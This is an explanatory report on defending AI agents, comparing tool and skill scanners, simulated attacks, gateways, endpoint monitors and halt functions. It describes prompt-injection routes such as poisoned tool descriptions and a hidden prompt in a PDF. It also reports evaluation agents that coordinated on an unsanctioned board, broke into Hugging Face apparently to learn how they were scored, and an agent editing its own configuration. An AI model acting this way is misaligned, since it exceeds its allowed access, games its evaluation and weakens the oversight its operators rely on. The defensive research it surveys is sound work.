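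NIST moved more slowly. In January 2026 it asked industry and researchers for advice on securing agents, as CADE Project's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reported. In November it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents, with comments due by 18 December. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who wrote the catalogue with Hamin and others, had earlier endorsed OWASP's agentic list as setting "a new standard". Some of the same people are therefore involved in both the industry's lists and the government's, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent.

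### How one estimate spread

OX originally estimated that "up to 200,000" instances were vulnerable, extrapolating from a much smaller count. VentureBeat presented this as an exact number in its headline, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. OX later presented it as a minimum in its marketing.

Some retellings were more careful. Rubinlake's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, an assessment of the OWASP list, kept the "up to" and gave the other two figures from OX's report, more than 150 million downloads and more than 7,000 exposed servers. But it presented all three as measures of the same problem, without mentioning that one server figure was extrapolated from the other. Rubinlake also cited audits that found neglect, such as abandoned servers and outdated protocol versions, to be more common than exotic attacks, which is probably more useful for most companies to know.

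Readers could easily find the estimate, but not Anthropic's argument that the behaviour was intended. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that covered the flaw in notes written with AI assistance, acknowledged in one of them that it could not find Anthropic's full reply. Anthropic is partly responsible, since its statements had reached the public mainly through OX.

OX drew attention to the STDIO transport, but the spread of its estimate of 200,000 exposed servers doesn't show that companies acted on it. Those that did may have started in the wrong place. The estimate might have led them to search for their own servers on the internet, but the more serious cases OX demonstrated were web applications that let visitors choose which command to run.

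### Break-ins by AI companies' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

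These break-ins differ from the prompt injections that security startups had been disclosing, because no outsider had fooled the agents at Hugging Face. A scanner that checks tool descriptions for hidden instructions would have found nothing.

The US government draws the same line. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies address "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. They count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. (The documents refer to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for it.)

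National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. That description overlooks both sets of guidance from May, but it reflects how much the break-ins had shifted the discussion from agents that attackers fool to agents that go beyond their task unprompted.

The timing helps separate the two causes. OWASP's agentic list, NIST's request for advice and the May guidance all came before July, so the Hugging Face break-in can't have prompted them. The break-in is a much more likely cause of the October practices, which deal with the same kind of event. NIST's plan to update its general incident-response guidance has a third cause. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the update grew out of a workshop that NIST held because the federal AI Action Plan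 had directed it to work on the subject.

The break-ins probably affected the market as well. PYMNTS's *Palo Alto Eyes $500 Million Purchase of Clutch Security* (2026) relays a report by The Information that they underlined the need for tools to identify, track and control agents, and that such risks had set off a series of acquisitions. But one of its examples, SailPoint's purchase of Entro Security, was in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Another, Okta's purchase of Permiso Security, was in July, and companies usually negotiate such deals for weeks or months, so the break-ins may have sped up the trend but didn't start it. PYMNTS also mentions rising demand from companies worried about new models that can find flaws in popular software, which has little to do with either cause.

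The October practices include giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list and sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. These measures also limit the damage when an attacker fools an agent. Sellers of identity products and gateways can therefore cite the break-ins more convincingly than sellers of scanners can.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, used disclosed AI agent incidents to argue for identity controls. He put the number of disclosed incidents at about 30 across four AI companies but his own tally at more than 80, so the count depends heavily on who is counting.

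PYMNTS doesn't report buyers' own reasons for purchasing security products. An organisation with nothing to sell could ask security chiefs whether each purchase was prompted by a published flaw, the break-ins, a regulator or an incident of their own. Without such a survey, the timing of deals is only indirect evidence, and vendors can credit whichever cause best suits their product.

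## Scanners and simulated attacks before an agent is used

A company can check a server or skill before an agent uses it. Cisco, Tencent and NVIDIA publish open-source scanners, so a first check costs little. In independent tests, however, one scanner's detection rate for malicious skills ranged from 2.5% to 95%, depending on its settings and on what the testers gave it to read. Straiker and Dreadnode sell simulated attacks, which test a complete agent instead of a single component but also have gaps.

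### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Invariant Labs' mcp-scan is now Snyk Agent Scan, according to Tenki, a seller of code-review software. To collect material to check, the scanner searches the configuration files of the agents on a machine, connects to each MCP server listed in them and retrieves the tool descriptions, as Snyk explains in its notes on version 0.4.17. It runs some checks on the user's machine and sends skills, tool names and descriptions to Snyk for the rest, according to Snyk's *Agent Scan*.

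The scanner has to start a local server to get its descriptions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) warned in *When MCP Servers Attack* that malicious startup code would therefore run before the scan had finished. Snyk's version asks the user for consent before it starts servers, which helps only if the user can recognise a suspicious command. Automated build systems have nobody to ask, so Snyk offers an option to skip the question, which it recommends only where someone has already checked every command.

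A scanner can judge text or code in several ways. Cisco's *MCP Scanner* lists three engines, which customers can use together or separately. The first applies fixed patterns written in YARA, a language for rules that identify malicious files. The second uses a language model to judge the material, and the third is Cisco's own inspection service. Cisco later added an engine that analyses a server's code when the source is available.

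Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard relies mostly on a language-model agent to check skills. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the check in three stages. The agent reads the files to learn what the skill is for, compares that stated purpose with the code, and then reviews its own findings and drops those that look mistaken. The scanner starts at 100 points and subtracts points for each remaining finding. It gives a score but no verdict, so Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or less as a decision to block. A single serious finding can lower the score that far.

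Scanners that combine rules with a model also differ in whether the model can remove the rules' findings. In Cisco's skill scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove anything the rules found. In NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a second model pass reviews all the findings and can discard them. Turning on the model in Cisco's scanner therefore won't reduce false alarms from the rules, but SkillSpector's second pass might.

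### What each design misses

Fixed patterns work best on code, where dangerous commands tend to look alike, and do badly when the attack is an ordinary English sentence. Yang and colleagues found that the rules in Cisco's skill scanner caught 7.5% of one collection of malicious skills written mostly in natural language. The same scanner caught 96.8% when used with a language model, Qwen3.6.

A model that reads only tool descriptions can interpret such sentences, but it can't detect what the code does. The fake Postmark server would have passed this kind of check, but code analysis could have caught the line that copied the emails. That analysis requires the source code, which the operator of a remote server usually doesn't provide.

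Antivirus engines miss different problems. ClawHub, the skill registry, sends skills to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about 70 such engines. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that these engines recognise known malware but don't detect when a skill asks for more authority than it needs. SkillSpector's strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse. Among 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review had labelled malicious, VirusTotal flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Among the 25,504 labelled suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%.

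Those percentages don't measure accuracy, because the automated review had used the scanners' results. The team also came from NVIDIA and the foundation behind ClawHub. But the pattern fits what the two products inspect, so a registry relying on only one would probably miss a whole type of danger.

All these designs check a server or skill as it is on the day of the scan, so they don't protect against a later rug pull.

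### Tests on MCP servers

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues published a test of mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard on 120 malicious servers they had built. They generated ten servers for each of 12 categories of attack, which they defined by the part of the server that carried the attack. mcp-scan flagged four of the 120.

All four had poisoned tool descriptions, which mcp-scan was built to find. Most of the other servers carried the attack in places it barely checked, such as the startup code or the command that launches the server. The low total therefore reflects the product's narrow scope more than its performance within that scope. Even so, it missed at least six of the ten servers in the category closest to its purpose.

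AI-Infra-Guard, running on GPT-4o, did better on code than on misleading text. It caught all ten servers with malicious startup code and eight of the ten with dangerous launch commands, but only four of ten poisoned tool descriptions and two of ten servers whose tools returned hostile output. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost around $0.50. The results weren't stable.

The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how often either product raises a false alarm. It is also more than a year old, and both the scanners and the models they use have changed since.

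In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) also tested for false alarms. In May 2026 they ran Cisco's MCP scanner on 260 servers. Half had a known flaw, and two security experts had examined the other half and found no such flaw. The flaws were programming mistakes in which a tool passes outside text unchecked to a system command, a web request or a file path. With GPT-5.4 as its judge, Cisco's scanner missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and flagged 32 of the other 130.

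Sun and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to the judge's reliance on tool descriptions and other information about the server. A file-reading tool has the same description whether or not its code checks the path. The judge also flagged sound tools because they could do powerful things. Cisco says its scanner analyses each tool's "definition, description and implementation", but the implementation seems to have played little part here. Sun and colleagues don't include Cisco's newer code-analysis engine in their list of components, so a customer who has the source code and uses that engine might get better results.

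VIPER-MCP, the researchers' own system, found 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. It traces input through the code to see whether the input reaches a dangerous function, then has an agent try to trigger the flaw, and counts the flaw only if the attempt has a visible effect. The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had originally discovered 67 of the 130 servers. But even if it found all 67 again, it must also have found at least 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Cisco's scanner found 27% of all 130. VIPER-MCP needs source code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The flaws it missed were of kinds it doesn't look for, such as database injection.

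### How many alarms are right

Half the servers in that test were vulnerable, which is far more than a company would expect to find in a registry. Suppose instead that 72 of 1,000 servers are vulnerable, the 7.2% that Hasan and colleagues measured with a general code checker. If Cisco's scanner made errors at the same rates as in the test, the results would be:

- Of the 72 vulnerable servers, it would flag 26.9%, or about 19.
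- Of the 928 sound servers, it would flag 24.6%, or about 228.
- Of the roughly 247 alarms, 19 would be right, or about 8%.

A server picked at random has a 7.2% chance of being vulnerable, and an alarm raises that chance by less than one percentage point. A pass barely lowers it, since about 53 of the 753 servers that the scanner would pass, or 7%, would be vulnerable. A company that investigated all 247 alarms would find hardly more vulnerable servers than one that picked 247 servers at random.

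The scanner barely distinguished vulnerable servers from sound ones, flagging 35 of 130 vulnerable servers and 32 of 130 sound ones. Sun and colleagues tested it only on coding mistakes, not on poisoned descriptions, which a judge that reads descriptions is more likely to catch.

VIPER-MCP's error rates would give a very different result. It raised no false alarms on 130 servers, so its false-alarm rate is unlikely to be above about 2.3%. Even at 2.3%, it would find about 66 of the 72 vulnerable servers and wrongly flag about 21 others, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be right.

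### Scanners of skills rarely agree

Registries run several scanners on the same skills, so the scanners' results can be compared. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined 61,990 ClawHub listings from June 2026 that had results from a language-model scanner, a static code scanner and VirusTotal. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446, or 1.8% of those. Koc and colleagues had found similarly little agreement in a ClawHub snapshot from 31 May, where all three scanners flagged only 468 of the 35,600 flagged skills.

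*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33.

The scanners look for different things, so low agreement doesn't prove that they are wrong. Xiong and Zhang therefore had two people with security experience judge 180 listings without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the listings that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal caught 25% and the static scanner caught 22%. The reviewers also thought that about 24% of the listings that no scanner had flagged needed attention.

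The reviewers flagged any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, so most of these listings were probably not malicious. The percentages cover only the 276 listings whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, and the rest of the registry may differ.

Holzbauer and colleagues instead examined how many alarms were justified. For 2,887 cases that both Cisco's skill scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, they had a model compare the skill with the GitHub project it came from. A skill that runs system commands, for example, looks less suspicious if it belongs to a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.5%, still looked suspicious. Two researchers also reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and considered all of them benign.

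The 0.5% figure probably underestimates how many of these skills are dangerous. It counts only skills that matched their project and whose project looked suspicious, so it leaves out harmful skills added to ordinary projects. Still, the study is good evidence that most alarms on skills are false. In the ClawHub reports that Yang and colleagues collected, SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the skills, and users are likely to ignore a warning that appears on nearly half of a catalogue.

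### Why one scanner's results vary so much

Three recent studies tested Cisco's skill scanner on skills already labelled malicious or harmless. In August, *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public sources and tested detectors on three of them. In November, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested commit d943c6 of the scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Yang and colleagues, also in November, used 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets.

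| Test of Cisco's skill scanner | Material scanned | Language model | What counted as a flag | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction text only | None, local checks only | High or critical finding | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole skill | None | High or critical finding | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole skill | Qwen3.6 (35B) | High or critical finding | 95% | 18% |
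| Truong-Le and colleagues | Whole skill | None | Any alert | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Whole skill | Qwen3 (8B) | Scanner's own verdict | 85% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only the main instruction text, so it couldn't find malicious code in a skill's scripts. Truong-Le and colleagues let the scanner read everything and, in the run without a model, counted even minor alerts. This setup caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. A customer can move between these results by changing a threshold, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

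Model size probably explains part of the gap between the two runs that used a language model, since Qwen3 8B is much smaller than Qwen3.6. The harmless skills also differed. Many of the harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' collection came from a public list that nobody had checked for security, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

SkillSpector's results varied even more. It caught none of the 839 malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' test, where it ran without its language model and saw only the instruction text. In Yang and colleagues' test, where it used a model and saw the whole skill, it caught between 69% and 94% of malicious skills. A third scanner, SkillFortify, flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the harmless ones in Wang and colleagues' test, so the skills it flagged were more likely to be harmless than the ones it didn't.

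Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the words in each skill. When they pooled skills from all sources and split them at random into training and test sets, it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless skills. On sources it had never seen, it still caught 96% of the malicious skills but flagged 62% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned how certain collections were written as well as what makes a skill malicious. A vendor could likewise underestimate its detector's false alarms if it tests the detector on examples similar to those used to build it.

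### The better results from November 2026

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors, and those that used a language model did far better than one would expect from the older figures. The table gives each detector's best result by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when both precision and recall are high.

| Detector | Model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
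| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93% | 6% | 0.94 |
| Cisco skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95% | 18% | 0.92 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 22% | 0.90 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 8% | 0.90 |
| skillscan-security | None | 85% | 50% | 0.77 |
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 7% | 0% | 0.14 |

The best detector in the study, skill-vetter, is a skill that gives a coding agent a procedure for reviewing other skills. None of the registries studied used it. ClawHub's rules blocked no harmless skills but missed 820 of the 886 malicious ones.

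Part of the improvement comes from which skills the test included. Yang and colleagues removed real-world skills with unclear intent and well-meant skills that did risky things. These are the hardest skills to judge. Most of the remaining malicious skills came from synthetic datasets, on which detectors tended to score higher than on skills from real registries.

The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of scanner. On one set of real-world skills, AI-Infra-Guard had an F1 of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its cost from about a tenth of a cent to 51 cents per skill, and the share of harmless skills it flagged rose from 6% to 31%.

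Yang and colleagues also read each detector's reports to find out why it made mistakes. More than a third of the false alarms they analysed involved access to credentials or local files. One detector blocked clawcall, a phone-call skill, for sending its API key to the service that issued the key, which is how such keys normally work.

When the model-based detectors missed a malicious skill, they had often detected the problem but misjudged it. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, the model identified a threat and then classified it as harmless or irrelevant. Cisco's scanner more often rated the finding too low to block the skill. These misjudgements may be easier to fix than failures to detect a threat. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to correct them, and its average F1 rose in eight of nine settings.

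Running a skill can also help settle doubtful cases. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system in which an agent tries out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, refuses harmful steps and records what the skill asked for. When the system only read the skills, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When it also used the sandbox records, it caught 63 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five harmless ones. This was a small test of the researchers' own system, and a single run may not reach the part of a skill that does harm.

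Because malicious skills are so rare, most alarms from even the best of these detectors would be false. *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious. At that rate, a registry of 100,000 skills would contain 160 malicious ones. With skill-vetter's best error rates, the registry would catch about 149 of them and wrongly flag about 6,300 harmless skills, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

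The alarms would still be useful to reviewers, who could find 93% of the malicious skills by reading the 6,400 flagged ones instead of all 100,000. A flagged skill would be about 14 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random. But a registry that automatically blocked every flagged skill would remove more than 40 harmless ones for each malicious one.

### Simulated attacks on whole agents

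The danger in Invariant's GitHub experiment came from combining the server and the agent, so scanning each part separately would have missed it. A simulated attack tests them together by trying to make a working agent do something harmful.

The tester starts with a library of attacks, each of which has a goal and a delivery method. For a mail assistant, the goal might be to send a confidential file outside the company, and the attack might arrive in an email, a web page or a tool's result. The target should be a copy of the customer's agent with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions, but with fake data. The tester can score an attempt by checking whether a fake secret reached an outside address, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether the agent's answer looks bad.

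Sun and colleagues also tested MCPSafetyScanner, an automated attacker that probes a server without reading its code and then writes a report. It flagged 56 of the 130 safe servers, often because it treated a tool's normal ability to read files as evidence of a break-in. It missed 83 of the 130 vulnerable servers, so customers can't treat a clean report as proof of safety.

Simulated attacks find more flaws when the results of failed attempts guide later ones. VIPER-MCP scores each attempt by how close it came to the flaw, then develops the most promising ones further. When Sun and colleagues made it choose among earlier attempts at random, it triggered flaws in 77 of the 130 vulnerable servers instead of 120. The weaker test would therefore have passed 43 more vulnerable servers.

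The result also depends on the application around the model. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack 15 times on each combination of application and model. A poisoned tool description never worked against GPT-4o in Cursor, but it worked every time against the same model in fast-agent, an open-source framework. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the application's standing instructions to its model), the attack worked in only 6.7% of attempts. A company that edits its agent's instructions or changes its model therefore needs to repeat the test.

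Some attacks didn't depend on the model's judgement. Malicious code that ran when a server started or a tool was called worked every time in every combination. Testing many models against such an attack would waste money, and a sandbox would be a better defence.

Testers can also miss a real weakness if they try an attack only a few times. An attack that works 18% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would cover only that attack. For instance, a test that repeated only Elad Meged's old attacks on Anthropic's agent would have missed the new ones he kept finding.

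A successful simulated attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that a route for attack exists. The company can then remove a permission or separate two tools to close the route, and rerun the attack after every later change to check that it stays closed.

None of these experiments tested Straiker's or Dreadnode's products, so they don't show how well either firm does the work. A buyer could test either service by planting a few known weaknesses in a copy of its own agent and counting how many the service finds. The copy should also include some harmless but powerful tools, to check whether the service reports those too.

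## Gateways and monitors that act while agents run

Tests before launch can't cover every email, web page or file that an agent will later read, so some firms sell products that check what an agent does while it runs. Suppose a sales agent reads an email from a stranger and is about to send a file of customer records to an outside address. A security product can inspect that action at a gateway between the agent and its email tool, on the employee's computer, or inside the agent's own software. Each location provides different information, but none makes it easy to determine whether the user wanted the file sent.

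### At the gateway

Runlayer, Ultra and Aurascape sell gateways. A customer sets its agents to connect to the gateway instead of connecting to each MCP server directly. The email then goes through these steps:

1. The agent's MCP client sends the gateway a call to the email tool, with the recipient, the message and the attachment as inputs.
2. The gateway identifies the agent and the user it is working for, for example from a signed token that comes with the call.
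3. It looks for a rule that covers the call. The company might have decided that customer records may go only to its own addresses.
4. It forwards the call, blocks it or edits it, perhaps by removing the attachment.
5. It logs the call and the decision.

A gateway can also hide tools from an agent. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a research gateway that shows each agent only the tools its role permits, and checks the permission again when the agent calls one. The second check is needed because a model may call a tool that wasn't on its list, after making up the name or reading it in hostile text. If the sales agent's role didn't include email, the agent couldn't send the file through the gateway, even if the stranger had fooled it.

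Gateways miss anything that doesn't pass through them. Many agents can run commands on the user's computer, and one of those commands could upload the file without any MCP call. A gateway also can't monitor what a server does after receiving a call, so it would have missed the hidden copies that the fake Postmark server sent.

Simple checks add almost no delay. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) measured a controller that applies a policy to each task and records what happened. The controller added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.28 milliseconds without it. A model typically takes 0.5 to 30 seconds to respond, according to *Prompts Don't Protect*, so a user wouldn't notice the added delay. A gateway that asks a second language model to judge each call would be much slower.

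The logs were a clearer drawback. After 1,000 small workflows, the controller held 10,003 log entries and its memory use had grown by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for a simple list of permissions. A company with thousands of busy agents therefore needs somewhere to store the logs and a policy for deleting them. It also has to connect every agent to the gateway and block direct routes to the same services. Otherwise, an employee can bypass the gateway by adding a server to an agent's settings.

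A broken gateway can fail closed, which blocks every call, or fail open, which lets every call through. Failing closed protects customer data but stops all the company's agents at once. A gateway can also let calls through unchecked while working as designed. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a research system that limits the resources a call may use. If the system has no stored description of a tool, it treats calls to that tool as out of scope and doesn't apply the policy, so a newly added tool might be the least controlled one.

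Companies with several gateways have to keep them consistent. In a test for *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), researchers withdrew a permission from two gateways but stopped one from applying the change. That gateway acknowledged the withdrawal but still allowed all 225 test calls, while the other denied all 225. Administrators should therefore try a forbidden call at each gateway before trusting its acknowledgement. The test doesn't measure how often this failure happens in practice, because the researchers caused it themselves.

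### A test of seven gateways

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven widely used gateways, including those of Amazon Web Services, LiteLLM and Enkrypt AI. Four give the model a full list of the available tools, a design the researchers call flattened. The other three give it a few search functions for finding the tools it needs, a design they call hierarchical.

The main experiment used 450 tasks in customer management, finance and travel. A third were ordinary work, a third were malicious requests from the user, and a third involved indirect attacks, which came through a tool or through data the agent read. Software checked whether the agent had completed the task or carried out the attack. The table gives the average for each design.

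| Agent | Gateway design | Ordinary tasks completed | Indirect attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's agent toolkit | Full list | 75.3% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's agent toolkit | Search | 47.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's agent toolkit | Full list | 87.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's agent toolkit | Search | 85.1% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Full list | 86.7% | 42.5% |
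| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Search | 71.8% | 15.6% |

With the stronger model, the search design stopped about a third of the attacks that worked with a full list, and agents completed almost as many tasks. With GPT-5.1, some of the apparent safety came from agents that couldn't do their jobs. Behind Enkrypt's gateway, GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's toolkit called tools that didn't exist, completed only 23.3% of ordinary tasks, and also failed at most of the attackers' tasks.

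Almost all of the real improvement was against attacks hidden in tools, because a model that searches for an email tool may never read the description of a malicious calculator tool. The design made little difference when the hostile text was in data that a tool returned, as when the sales agent reads the stranger's email, and no difference when users made malicious requests.

The search design also scales better. After the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools, GPT-5.4 processed about 233,300 tokens per turn with a full list but only 12,600 with search. The average task took 64.1 seconds with a full list and 38.7 with search. With no extra tools, the full list was faster, at 20.8 seconds against 30.1, because the model didn't have to search.

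Zheng and colleagues ran the main experiment once, with each gateway on its default settings. They therefore tested how gateways present tools, not the rules a customer would write to stop a file from leaving, which are a large part of what a security buyer pays for.

### On the employee's computer

Manifold and Pluto sell endpoint monitors, which watch the processes and network connections on employees' computers. In the example, such a monitor could record that the agent's process opened the customer file and then contacted a mail service. It could also record the upload command that a gateway would miss.

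Manifold's product maps the agents on a company's computers and flags any that depart from their normal behaviour, according to Manifold (2026). The company argues that coding agents are especially easy to miss. Developers read whole codebases and run system commands all day. Ordinary endpoint products flag this activity as malicious, so companies often exempt developers from the usual policies. An agent on a developer's laptop does the same things under the same exemption.

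The monitor may detect the laptop's connection to the mail service but not the email's recipient, because the connection is normally encrypted. It also detects little of what an agent does if the agent runs on another company's servers, as many Copilot Studio and Agentforce agents do.

Finding the agents is itself difficult. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists several hard cases for a detector, such as an agent that runs for only a few seconds, one inside a Linux environment on a Windows machine, and one that reaches its model through an undeclared relay. The detector can use the computer's record of looking up the model provider's address, but that record lasts only a short time after an agent starts. The researchers scanned within seconds of each start and describe this as a favourable case. A company that scans once a day would have less evidence.

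Manifold says customers can set up its product in days, on their existing infrastructure and without a gateway. Its announcement describes flagging and investigating actions but doesn't mention blocking them in advance. A monitor that only watches needn't delay the agent, but the agent may have already sent an email by the time anyone reads the alert about it. If the monitor crashes, the agent probably carries on as before, so the security team has to notice that the reports have stopped.

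### Inside the agent's software

Some agent software has hooks, points at which it pauses and runs another program's code. Capsule's ClawGuard runs its check at a hook, where it may have access to the user's request, the stranger's email and the pending call together. Gateways and endpoint monitors normally have access to less of this context.

Capsule's commercial product uses small language models trained to judge actions in context. One of the company's investors called the protection "low-latency" in the launch announcement reported by Help Net Security, which gave no measurement. The product needs no proxy or gateway, but it must support each agent platform separately. At launch it supported five, including Cursor, Claude Code and ServiceNow. It would not cover an agent that an employee installed on another platform.

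Rein Security uses a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside the agent. According to The Paypers, the sidecar can monitor each line of code the agent runs and each resource it opens, and can block harmful actions. Rein says it protected a large company's onboarding agent after the agent opened a PDF with a hidden prompt injection. The account doesn't include the customer's name or the number of harmless actions the product blocked.

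Market Business News points out that Rein's deployment figures come from the company and don't measure how many incidents its product prevents. It also cites OWASP's advice that monitoring can't replace access controls in the system that receives a request. In the example, the customer database could refuse to export all its records to a sales agent even if every monitor had failed.

Kontext evaluates each action based on the agent's identity, what the agent is trying to do, the target and the task it was given. Customers can start in an observe mode, which reports the actions Kontext would have blocked but lets them proceed. Tech.eu says the software sits between agents and their tools, which is also where a gateway sits, so a product's category isn't a reliable guide to what it can monitor.

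If an agent can edit its own settings, it might remove a check that runs inside its software, much as Windsurf's agent added a server to its own configuration in OX Security's demonstration. The software also needs a rule for what happens if the check doesn't respond. Capsule, Rein and Kontext don't explain in their launch and funding announcements whether their products let the action proceed in that case.

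*AgentCanary* (2026) tested three open-source runtime defences: ClawKeeper, Adversa AI's SecureClaw and Knostic's Shield. The researchers added each one to an agent and ran the agent with five open models. The defences sometimes made agents less useful, and a few combinations scored worse overall than the same agent with no defence.

### Halt functions

On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced the AI Kill Switch, a feature of its agent-monitoring product Falcon Guardian. Administrators can use it to stop a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to their company's network. CrowdStrike says the product logs each use.

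At launch, the function stopped agents through gateway controls, and Asianet Newsable reported that CrowdStrike planned to add direct termination on employees' computers later. For now, an agent that works locally and never uses the gateway might keep running, although without access to the company's network. The gateway was still in a test version in September, with general release due the following quarter, according to SiliconANGLE.

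Falcon Guardian can also block every agent that isn't on a company's approved list. This wouldn't stop the sales agent, which the company presumably approved, but it would keep unknown agents away from the customer file.

Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI sell similar tools for stopping agents. Trust3's can stop an agent automatically when the agent's security score falls below a set level, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. This is faster than waiting for a person to act, but a false alarm could interrupt important work.

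People are often too slow to prevent an agent's first harmful action. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,047 test sessions with an agent, half of which lasted less than nine seconds. Real tasks often take longer, but an agent can send an email in a moment. An administrator who used the halt function after an alert would probably be too late to stop the agent from sending the customer file, but could still stop it from sending a second one.

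Ariel Parnes of Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easy compared with knowing in time which one to stop (*CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*). Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is sound. CrowdStrike's product also includes detection, so the value of its halt function depends largely on how good that detection is.

### When a permitted action is the wrong one

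Detection is hard because the sales agent may have permission for everything it does. Its job includes reading customer records and emailing people outside the company. On another day, a manager might ask it to send the same file to the company's auditor. Jens Ernstberger, a co-founder of Kontext, told Tech.eu that an agent can "use an approved tool, and still take an action no one authorized".

A rule about tools and permissions can't separate the two cases, so a product has to infer what the user wanted. Kontext, for example, compares the action with the assigned task. If the user asked for a quote for one customer, a file about all customers doesn't fit the task. This works well for narrow tasks but badly for a request such as "deal with my inbox", which could justify almost any email.

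Manifold compares an agent's behaviour with what it normally does. An agent will stand out the first time it sends an attachment to a new address, but so will an agent whose user has just been given a new project. An attack can also look ordinary. King and colleagues found that typical attacks and typical harmless sessions were nearly the same on their most useful measures of operating-system activity, and that only extreme cases set them apart.

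A product can also check where an instruction came from. If the outside address appeared only in a stranger's email, the product could block the call or ask the user. King and colleagues describe CaMeL, a research system that works out the steps and data flows from the user's request and then restricts the agent's tool calls to them. But other people's messages can also contain legitimate instructions. A customer may ask for an invoice to be sent to a new accountant, for example, and a strict system would treat that request the same way as the attack.

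Tracking the source of instructions wouldn't have identified the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because no outsider had given them any. Comparing the agents' actions with their task might have worked better, since breaking into another company wasn't part of the evaluation.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security research, attributes input filters' false alarms partly to limited accuracy, but more to unclear boundaries between safe and unsafe instructions. If so, better models will solve only part of the problem, because a product can't be expected to correctly enforce a rule the company hasn't set, such as who may receive customer records.

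### Fixed rules and language-model judges

A fixed rule for the example might block any email to an outside recipient if customer records are attached. The result is the same each time, and an administrator can read the rule. But it would block the email to the auditor, and it would miss customer records that the agent had pasted into the message. A language model acting as a judge could recognize both cases, but it could also misjudge them.

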